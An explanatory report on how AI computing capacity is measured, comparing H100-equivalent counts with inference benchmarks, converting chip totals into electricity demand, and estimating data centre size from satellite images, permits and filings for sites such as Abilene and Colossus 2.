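### Why arithmetic speed can mislead

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once and saves a record of it, called the KV cache, in the chips' memory. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long each stage takes when a rack of 72 B200s runs Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters.

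Suppose 100 users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 tokens back. Reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than one millisecond of moving data in and out of memory. When the chips write the replies, loading data takes longer than arithmetic. Each step writes one token for every user and requires loading the entire model from memory again, which is 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per number. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so each load takes 0.87 milliseconds and a thousand loads take 868 milliseconds. Loading the users' KV caches adds about 50 milliseconds in total. The arithmetic for the thousand steps takes at most 50 milliseconds.

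In this example, doubling the speed of the memory (its bandwidth) would halve the time the writing stage takes, while doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would barely change it. Operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by having the chips read new prompts while they write answers to old ones. Memory then remains the limit until about 870 people share the rack, beyond which arithmetic is the limit. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that change comes at about 130 people.

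The calculation assumes perfect hardware, so Epoch AI fitted it to 111 test runs of a closely related model on Nvidia chips. In the fitted version, the chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The memory figure is so low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend passing data to each other, which the calculation doesn't model separately. A model this large has to be spread over many chips, so the links between them can also slow it down.

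On this basis, the B200s and B300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second in response to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in response to 128,000-token prompts. The "inference capacity" of the same chips therefore differs fortyfold between the two prompt lengths.

Nvidia's H200 is a real example of this. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so Epoch AI counts it as one H100e, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with more memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35) and more memory (141 gigabytes against 80). *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that it produces up to 1.9 times the H100's output on one Llama model. That is probably the most favourable case, but H100e would not reflect even half that gain.

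### Measuring instead of reading the specifications

An alternative is to run real models on real chips and count the tokens. SemiAnalysis has done this since October 2025 with a public benchmark now called InferenceX. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result comes from a published script that anyone with the same hardware can run. The results include tokens per second per chip, per user and per megawatt, as well as cost and electricity per token. SemiAnalysis repeats a test whenever the software or the model changes, because software improvements keep raising the output of installed chips (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025, *InferenceMAX*).

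In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test based on AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps and reread their growing history at each one. The firm recorded 393 of its own sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and replayed the pattern of requests with the text replaced (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Nearly all of that input repeats earlier steps, so a server that still has the KV cache can skip most of the arithmetic for reading it and mainly needs room to keep the cache.

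The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and the same memory bandwidth. A B300 server running 384 sessions at once read 91% of the repeated text from its fast memory. A B200 server running about half as many sessions read only 73% from fast memory and had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory. But Quilici and colleagues found that the two chips performed about equally well for their cost, except when the servers were heavily loaded.

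The gap between paper and measured performance was much larger for older chips. On Qwen3.5, the B300 delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, it offers only about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per dollar of purchase price. The two comparisons use different measures of cost, and the B300 ran Qwen3.5 with 4-bit numbers, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

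These measurements depend so heavily on the model and the software that no single number for AMD's MI355X would fit all three of the following results. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the B200 per dollar in one comparison until 21 August 2026, when an update to a widely used program for running models put the B200 ahead. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips did more than 20 times better than AMD's at one response speed. On Kimi K3, AMD's chip beat Nvidia's 72-chip B300 rack for part of the range, with the two running different software.

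### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. Li combined the index with the chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year (doubling about every five and a half months), while its capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold (doubling about every nine months).

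If the stock at the start of the year is 1 in both units, the chips added during the year contribute 1.6 units of 8-bit compute and 3.6 units of agentic inference. Each H100e added therefore provides about 2.25 times as much agentic inference as the average H100e already in place. This assumes that each chip's score stays fixed and that no chips are retired. If better software raised the scores during the year, it accounts for some of the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference.

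Six months earlier, Epoch AI had found hardly any such gap. Its May article estimated that 8-bit compute was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and concluded that inference capacity was growing at the slower of the two rates for both short and long prompts. The difference may arise because the May calculation assumed that chips process every prompt from scratch, which takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas agents mostly reuse text they have already processed. The two estimates also cover different periods. Until someone reconciles them, the 4.6 figure is better read as the result for one kind of work in one year than as the general trend in inference.

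### The basket problem

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. Prices of different goods rise at different rates, so an inflation figure depends on the basket of goods used to weight them. Chips' abilities also improve at different rates, so a compute total depends on the mix of work used to weight them. The table shows, by four measures, how much capacity grows for a hypothetical company that owns a million H100s and buys a million more chips.

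| Measure of capacity | After adding a million H200s | After adding a million B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.0× | 3.5× |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2.0× | 6.1× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 3.4× |
| Memory size | 2.8× | 3.3× |

If a company's work is limited by memory, counting eight-bit operations understates the growth from its H200s and slightly overstates the growth from its B200s. So no fixed correction can turn an H100e growth rate into a growth rate for memory-bound work. A doubling time for "AI compute" means little without its unit, and published doubling times in different units can't be compared.

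The basket of tasks changes from year to year. A 2023 basket would consist mainly of short chatbot questions, while a 2026 basket would include long agent sessions, on which newer chips do relatively better because their designers had such work in mind. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that even among agentic tasks, the amount of arithmetic needed for each byte of memory traffic varies substantially with the model and the job. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that experienced users design models around particular hardware, so a model made for one chip may perform poorly on another, and a benchmark based on that model will favour the first.

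### The case for the simple unit

H100e is well suited to counting the world's chips because it can be calculated from a specification sheet alone. InferenceX covers the main Nvidia and AMD chips, the TPUv7 and OpenAI's new chip, but not Google's older chips or any of Amazon's or Huawei's. The missing chips made up more than a quarter of the compute sold by late 2025. InferenceX's tests also use openly available models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of theirs, so outsiders can't tell how closely the tests match the work most of the chips do.

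The simple unit also does not change over time. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e in both 2023 and 2030, so the total changes only when chips are added or retired, or when someone corrects the count. A total based on measured output could rise overnight because of a software update, as the B200's results did in August.

Finally, Epoch AI argues that operations per second remain the most useful single measure because AI chips exist to perform operations. H100e is also the only one of these units that relates directly to training compute, which researchers count in operations. Given an estimate of utilisation, researchers can use peak operations, but not an inference index, to calculate how many training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations the world's chips could complete in a year. For estimating how many coding agents those chips could serve, the newer index is probably the better guide, and the 2.6-fold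 rate is likely to be too low.

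## From chips to electricity

A total in H100e doesn't convert directly into watts, so estimates of AI's power demand start from each chip model's rated power and add the power used by everything else a data centre needs to run the chips.

### From the chip to the grid connection

An H100 server contains eight chips rated at 700 W each, or 5.6 kW in total. Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kW. The other 4.6 kW is for the rest of the server, which in Nvidia's own version includes 12 fan modules (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*).

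Nvidia sells most of its B200 chips in the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them. At 1,200 W each, the chips total 86 kW. Epoch AI puts the whole rack at 1,833 W per chip, or 132 kW, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure of up to 130 kW. Parts other than the AI chips take about 35% of the rack's power, compared with 45% in the H100 server. Liquid cooling probably explains some of the difference, because piping liquid directly to the chips reduces the power needed for fans.

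Network switches and a few machines that manage the cluster sit outside the servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for these, a figure from Nvidia's reference design for GB200 clusters that it applies to all chips. Its model of OpenAI's computing power uses a range of 0% to 35%. The last step is to add cooling and electrical losses, which Epoch AI assumes add 40% in most data centres when they run at full power, and 20% in those of "hyperscalers", the companies such as Google and Amazon that run data centres on the largest scale.

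| Part of the power | H100 server (8 chips) | GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5.6 kW | 86 kW |
| Rest of the server or rack | 4.6 kW | 46 kW |
| Network between servers, management machines | 1.4 kW | 19 kW |
| IT power | 11.6 kW | 151 kW |
| Cooling and electrical losses (40%) | 4.7 kW | 60 kW |
| Facility power | 16.3 kW | 211 kW |
| Facility power ÷ rated chip power | 2.9 | 2.4 |
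| The same ratio with cooling and losses at 20% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The figures in the H100 column may be a little high. In earlier work on GPU clusters, Epoch AI treated the server's power rating as already covering network switches. Leaving out the separate 14% for switches would lower the ratio from 2.9 to about 2.5.

The 40% and 20% are values of "peak PUE", the ratio at full power, whereas PUE normally means the average over a year. The peak is usually somewhat higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. Estimating a year's electricity requires the average, although the peak is needed for planning a grid connection. Published averages vary widely. Google reported 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical rented site, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, found 1.44 among sites of at least 30 MW.

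PUE can also be misleading when cooling methods change. Server fans count as IT equipment, so replacing them with pumps outside the server lowers IT power and adds to the building's overhead. PUE can then get worse even if the data centre uses less electricity in total.

### The 30-gigawatt estimate

Epoch AI reached its figure of 30 GW by multiplying the total rated power of all chips sold by the end of 2025 by 2.5. Nvidia, Google and AMD had not yet published accounts for the last weeks of 2025, so Epoch AI extended each company's average growth since early 2024 to cover them.

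The multiplier of 2.5 comes from the GB200 rack. Epoch AI multiplies factors of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for the network and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which gives 2.44. Using the hyperscalers' 1.2 for cooling and losses instead gives 2.1, which probably explains the "roughly twice" on Epoch AI's database page. With a multiplier of 2.1, the estimate would be 25 GW instead of 30 GW.

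The H100 has a larger overhead than the B200, so neither multiplier fits every chip. According to Epoch AI's January table, the H100's generation makes up about 30% of the rated power of all chips sold. Weighting the overheads by share of rated power gives a multiplier of about 2.2 with hyperscale cooling and 2.6 with ordinary cooling, so the total would be between 26 and 31 GW.

The chips' ratings are a smaller source of error. Epoch AI uses 1,200 W for every B200 and 1,400 W for every B300, but *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), which tested the chips in ordinary eight-chip servers, lists limits of 1,000 W and 1,100 W. If every Blackwell chip in the January table had the lower rating, the chips' total power would fall by about 0.6 GW, or 5%. The true correction is smaller because most buyers choose the 72-chip racks.

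So 30 GW is a reasonable estimate of the power all these chips could draw at once, but not of the power they actually drew.

### What servers draw in practice

The most detailed public test of a whole H100 server took place at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the server's power draw under different workloads, measured at the rack's electrical supply.

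| Work | Median power | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| The same, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model (Llama 2, 13 billion parameters) | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of the AI chips | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of the AI chips and ordinary processors | 8.43 kW | 83% |

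Even when the stress test pushed every part of the server as hard as it could, the server drew 17% less power than its rating. Real language-model training came within about half a kilowatt of that maximum. Each rack at Brookhaven held five of these servers and had a power supply sized for their rating plus a safety margin. Because the servers drew less than their rating, Latif and colleagues concluded that each rack could power a sixth without reducing the margin.

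One server in one laboratory might not be typical, and large models train on many servers at once. Newkirk and colleagues therefore combined the Brookhaven data with measurements that Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that rents out AI servers, submitted to the MLPerf benchmark. The combined data cover nine training runs on 1 to 64 servers.

Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW. The largest run, a version of GPT-3 on 64 servers, averaged 7.67 kW, or 75% of the rating, so spreading a model across many machines didn't push the average above what Brookhaven found. The five language-model runs averaged 7.2 kW, or 70%. That average includes a run of about two minutes on 64 servers that averaged 5.9 kW, perhaps because starting and stopping took up much of the time. The highest single reading was 8.76 kW, 86% of the rating.

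Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the number of operations it performs in each training step. Predicted power starts at the idle level, rises with the number of operations, and levels off towards a ceiling. When they tested the formula on other runs, it was off by 11.4% on average, while estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37%. The sample is small, and they left out the image-classifier run with small batches because its power followed a different pattern.

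Power use can swing widely around its average. During language-model training, thousands of chips compute at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so their power rises and falls in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud servers, in which training peaks left only about 3% of the available power unused, compared with about 21% for inference. These figures are consistent with the Brookhaven averages because they describe peaks. Data centre operators have to provide enough power for the peaks, but their electricity bill depends on the average. In inference, where users' requests arrive at different times, the earlier study's method of limiting power at busy moments let operators fit about 30% more servers within the same supply.

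Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies measured the power draw of H100s ten times a second to capture these swings. They ran language models, an image generator and inference, then combined the recorded patterns into a model of a whole data centre. Some of their readings come from Nvidia's built-in power sensor, which has an error of about ±5%.

The whole-server measurements above are all for H100s. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* tests the B200 and B300, sampling power 20 times a second through the same kind of sensor. The sensor measures only the chip's board, so its readings can show how close a chip gets to its own limit but can't be used to check Epoch AI's figure of 1.53 for the rest of the GB200 rack. Applying the H100's load factor to Blackwell racks is therefore an assumption. The factor could be too low, because tighter design leaves less unused margin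 in a server's rating, or too high, if the newer chips wait for data more often.

### A plausible load factor

A server's average power depends on how much it draws while working and how often it works. H100 servers draw 18% of their rated power when idle, and 75% is a fair estimate for when they are training language models. If a server works 90% of the time, its load factor (average power as a share of rated power) is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 18%, or 69%. The load factor is 58% if the server works 70% of the time and 47% if it works half the time.

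The share of time that AI servers spend working is harder to estimate. Daniel Bizo of the Uptime Institute thinks average use is "probably closer to 70%" even for training, and that this is generous given the spare capacity at many cloud companies, but he gives no measurements (Bizo (2025), in *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*). Large developers that are short of chips have good reason to use them more fully, and smaller customers may use theirs much less. A load factor of about 60% of rated IT power seems the best single value, with a range of 45 to 70%.

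The load factor needs a small adjustment before applying it to Epoch AI's 30 GW, because that total includes peak cooling. Using an average PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.4 would lower the load factor to about 55%.

This 55% load factor is well below the 80% in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, but the example's overhead factor of 2 was also below the table's 2.9. The differences cancel because 70 MW of chips times 2.9 times 55% is 112 MW, the same average draw as before, so the example's estimate of 0.98 TWh is unchanged. The overhead factor and the load factor have to be based on the same assumption about server power. An operator who sizes a building for the servers' actual draw will have a lower overhead factor and a higher load factor than one who uses the manufacturer's ratings, though both may use the same amount of electricity. The 140 MW reported for xAI's first Memphis site is consistent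 with sizing for actual draw, since 100,000 H100s training a language model at Brookhaven's measured draw would need about 135 MW with hyperscale cooling.

### Why a busy chip may do little arithmetic

The two image-classifier runs at Brookhaven show that power does not rise in proportion to computing speed. Both trained the same model by passing the same 50,000 images through it 200 times, so they needed the same amount of arithmetic. The run with small batches took 1,605 minutes and the run with large batches took 315. The server therefore computed about five times as fast in the second run, but its power rose by only a third. The slower run used 123 kWh of electricity and the faster one 30 kWh.

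Newkirk and colleagues think that the small batches caused frequent memory transfers that held the chips back. A server uses electricity even when its arithmetic units are idle. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW at idle to keep its chips, processors, memory and fans running. Moving data between a chip and its memory, or from one chip to another, takes additional power, and so does arithmetic. While a chip waits for data, the server still uses electricity for everything except the arithmetic.

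Language models run into the same limit when they write answers. In the earlier example of 72 B200s serving Kimi K2.6 to 100 users, the arithmetic units are busy for only about 5% of the writing stage, but the memory runs at full speed throughout.

Number formats widen the difference. A chip that trains in 16-bit numbers at full speed for a year would have a utilisation of only about 50% on the 8-bit H100e scale.

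Monitoring software reports "GPU utilisation", which usually means the share of time during which a chip was running anything at all. The Brookhaven language-model run had a GPU utilisation of 93%. This measure doesn't show how close the chips came to their peak operations per second, so a company's utilisation figure can be used to estimate its electricity use but not its number of operations. For the same reason, an electricity bill alone is not enough to work out how many operations a data centre performed.

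### Models of what AI draws

The Uptime Institute publishes one of the few estimates of actual power draw. Its model starts with Nvidia's chip shipments, takes the chips' power from their specifications, and lowers the total to account for how often servers are in use and how heavily they are loaded. In May 2025, Bizo reported that generative AI had added 2.5 GW of IT load worldwide by the end of March, and projected 5 GW by the end of the year. The previous version of the model had estimated nearly 2 GW for March.

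The 5 GW figure and Epoch AI's 30 GW figure are for the same date, and they differ sixfold mostly because they cover different things. The steps below use this section's estimates to get from one to the other.

| Step | Power remaining |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's maximum for all chips sold by the end of 2025 | 30 GW |
| Without cooling and electrical losses (divide by 1.4) | 21 GW |
| Without chips sold in the last quarter, which were probably not yet running | 17 GW |
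| At a load factor of 60% | 10 GW |
| Nvidia's chips only (about 64% of rated power) | 6.5 GW |
| Uptime Institute's projection for generative AI | 5 GW |

The last gap is small, and ordinary factors could explain it. Many Nvidia chips run recommender systems and other work outside generative AI, and Bizo made the projection before anyone knew how many chips Nvidia would sell in the second half of the year. The fourth row depends most on judgement, since it would be about 8 GW with a load factor of 45% and about 12 GW with one of 70%.

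Uptime projects that generative AI will add about 1.1 GW of IT load per quarter from the start of 2026, which is almost certainly too low for AI as a whole. The AI chips sold by all designers in the third quarter of 2025 had a combined rated power of 2.1 GW. Servers and networks bring the total to nearly 4 GW, which would add about 2.3 GW of load at a load factor of 60%. Bizo cites Goldman Sachs data showing that the world typically adds 2 to 3 GW of data centre capacity in a quarter, so one quarter's chips would use most of a quarter's new capacity.

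In the same article, Bizo gives about 38 TWh as the annualised consumption for 5 GW of IT load at an average PUE of 1.3, but 5 GW running all year at that PUE would use 57 TWh. Thirty-eight TWh implies an average IT load of about 3.3 GW, which would fit calendar 2025 as a whole if the load rose from about 2 GW in January to 5 GW in December. The figure is therefore probably better read as total consumption for 2025 than as the annualised rate at the end of the year.

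In 2025, Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the electricity use of digital technology, started instead from the industry's capacity for packaging, the step that joins an AI chip's silicon to its memory. Advanced AI chips need this step, so packaging capacity limits how many can be made. A count from packaging doesn't depend on guesses about Nvidia's prices, so it is a useful check on a count from revenue. Its main unknowns are how much of the capacity goes to AI chips and how many of the packaged chips work. It also counts chips earlier than sales figures do, so more of them will still be on their way to a data centre. Converting the count to electricity demand requires the same three inputs as the other methods, which are rated power, overhead and load factor. Two estimates that agree on the number of chips can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in gigawatts.

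### Why power grows more slowly than compute

The faster chips become more efficient, the more growth in computing power outpaces growth in the electrical power they need. Dividing a chip's rated power by its H100e value gives the watts needed to provide one H100e. The table shows this figure, calculated from the power ratings and H100e conversions in Epoch AI's January data.

| Chip | Rated power | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
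|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 340 W | 0.14 | 2,450 |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| TPU v5e | 225 W | 0.20 | 1,130 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 0.77 | 910 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 0.67 | 740 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 |
| AMD MI300X | 750 W | 1.32 | 570 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 2.53 | 550 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 2.53 | 475 |
| AMD MI350X | 1,000 W | 2.33 | 430 |
| TPUv7 | 960 W | 2.33 | 410 |
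| TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 410 |

Chip power per H100e fell by a factor of 2.7 between the A100 (2020) and the B200 (2024), so computation per watt rose by about 28% a year. IT power per H100e, which includes the equipment around the chips, fell by a factor of 3.5, from about 2,900 W with A100s to 1,450 W with H100s and 830 W with B200s in racks. Computation per watt for the whole system therefore rose faster, by about 37% a year, because the other equipment used a shrinking share of the total power. That is close to the trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared the 16-bit speed per watt of the best chips of each period.

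The link between the two growth rates follows from the definition. Rated power equals computing power multiplied by watts per H100e, so over any period:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in efficiency

If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows 1.8-fold. If compute doubles every 9 months and efficiency every 24 months, power doubles about every 14 months. These figures are for rated chip power. Electricity use also depends on any change in overhead or load factor.

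The next table applies it to four cases. The first two use the January data. The first leaves out Amazon's oldest chips because the table has no power rating for them. The third uses the finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that, at record-holding sites, computing power has doubled every seven months and power capacity every ten months.

| Case | Growth in compute per year | Growth in power per year | Implied gain in efficiency |
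|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter, early 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7× | 2.0× | 1.33× |
| All chips sold to date, during 2025 | 2.9× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Largest single data centre, since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 3× | 1.3× |

In all four cases, efficiency has recently improved by 30 to 40% a year. The cases aren't independent, though, because they all use Epoch AI's conversions from chips to H100e, and the OpenAI case also uses Epoch AI's assumptions about server power.

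The gain was uneven. The average chip sold in the first three quarters of 2024 needed 810 to 840 W per H100e. As Blackwell and the TPU v6e replaced older models, the figure fell to about 610 W in the first quarter of 2025. It then fell more slowly, to about 545 W by the third quarter, because the newest models in the table brought no further improvement. The TPUv7 needs as many watts per H100e as the v6e, and the B300 needs more than the B200 because Nvidia raised the chip's power limit and added memory without raising its 8-bit speed. Once buyers have finished switching to the current generation, further gains will depend on newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin.

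For work that depends on memory, the improvement has been smaller still. An H200 moves 4.8 terabytes per second to and from memory at a rated power of 700 W, or 6.9 gigabytes per second per watt. The newer B200 moves 8 terabytes per second at 1,200 W, which is slightly worse at 6.7 gigabytes per second per watt. Per watt of IT power, the B200 is about 16% better, but only because server overhead makes up a smaller share of its power.

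If efficiency improves more slowly, power grows faster for the same growth in compute. If compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to about September 2026 and efficiency improved by the usual 40%, the rated power of the chips rose 1.9-fold, from about 11 GW to about 20 GW. If the chips sold during that year were no more efficient than those sold in the third quarter of 2025, the total would be about 25 GW instead. Multiplying by 2.5 gives a maximum facility demand of roughly 50 GW in the first case and 62 GW in the second.

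## Counting data centres from satellite images and permits

The gigawatt totals so far all start from chip sales. Another way to estimate capacity is from the buildings, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment, generators and grid connections large enough to be visible in satellite images. Epoch AI does this for its AI Data Centers database and publishes its method.

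### Sizing a data centre from outside

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers check for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

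The cooling equipment gives the best visual clue to size, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. A formula then converts cooling to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

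The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Epoch AI tested the model on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and got a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 MW of IT power, so the towers could remove more than two and a half times the heat the computers produce. Spare towers or plans for denser equipment could explain the gap. An accurate measurement of the towers would therefore not have been enough to estimate the site's IT power.

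The specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though this is a weak test because Epoch had tuned the model on the same cases. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a range of roughly 70 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

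Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number of generators and their power. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so the generators' total power can be used to estimate it. This estimate may be too low for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have less backup power. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Only some local governments publish them online.

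Researchers date construction by comparing successive images. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are too coarse to show individual fans, but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power. If the company hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had bought about a quarter earlier.

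### OpenAI's site in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and the developer Crusoe runs the facility. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports and others came from Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips. It judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building. A B200 in a 72-chip rack needs about 2,090 W of IT power, including servers and network, so 103 MW would run about 49,000 of them. Epoch AI assumes 50,000 per building, or 127,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip.

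Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows how the researchers dated each stage.

| Operational from | Main evidence | Buildings | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live; Building 1 looked finished, Building 2 didn't | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing; Building 2 looked finished by mid-January | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
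| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but Oracle reported only 200 MW running in late April | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | Estimated from the pace of Building 3 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

Applied to the whole site, a factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. Oracle's figure makes a large error unlikely, because 618 MW is exactly six times 103 MW. (Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project, so they may have been quoting the same number.)

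The start dates of the last two buildings are less certain. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had started running seven months later, in April, and so estimated that Building 8 would start in October. But its own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, and an eight-month wait would put Building 8's start in late November.

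### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2 in Memphis belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In September 2025, images showed 121 air-cooled chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares this estimate with SpaceX's S-1 filing, which companies submit before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", so the estimate from the chillers was within 5% of the reported figure.

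The filing also describes a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors using 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more using over 400 MW. With the first cluster, the total is 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as server power alone and adds 14% for the network, which gives 946 MW of IT power for 1.11 million H100e. Its separate estimates for June 2026 were about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and 900 MW based on the power supply.

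Both are below 946 MW, and if "compute power" already included the network, the total would be 830 MW, which fits the cooling better. However, the first cluster's figures suggest that "compute power" excludes the network. By Epoch AI's figures, 110,000 B200s in racks need about 202 MW for servers alone and 230 MW with the network, and the filing's 210 MW is closer to the servers-only figure. The dispute affects only the power estimate, because SpaceX disclosed the number of chips.

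The filing can also be used to check Abilene's compute. It implies about 2,000 W of server power per GB300 processor, or 2,280 W with the network. At that power, an Abilene building filled with these newer chips would hold about 45,000 of them, or 114,000 H100e, which is 10% less than Epoch AI's estimate.

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to the 1,037 MW campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Colossus 2 already led in compute, ahead of New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e, because it needs about 850 W of IT power per H100e, compared with about 1,270 W at New Carlisle. Epoch AI has since raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which puts it first on both measures.

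Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. The researchers concluded that its buildings were running, based partly on coloured smears around the cooling fans. A satellite's camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a smear that a still one doesn't. Parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers were further signs.

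Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, based on an earlier figure of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2. The newer figure lowers the share to 5.5%. Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power, so it needs about two and a half times as many watts per H100e, using the earlier compute figure.

Epoch AI estimates Horinger's compute by multiplying the number of chips each building could hold by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Satellite images can't confirm that this share applies to Horinger. If its racks were full, it would have about 107,000 H100e, or nearly 10% of the earlier figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100e and 221 MW for a larger campus, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance.

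### How much of the world's compute the databases cover

The AI Data Centers database covered 75 sites in early August 2026 and 86 in mid-September, when Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites held 44% of global AI compute. The latest edition covers 99 sites. Epoch AI estimated the share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Coverage is the compute at the listed sites divided by the compute that all the world's chips should provide. Epoch AI estimated coverage of 26% for 31 March 2026. It divided the 5.2 million H100e at operational sites by the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to deploy. If deployment took six months, the divisor would be about 16 million and coverage about a third. If chips missing from the sales database made up a tenth of the world total, coverage would fall to 23%.

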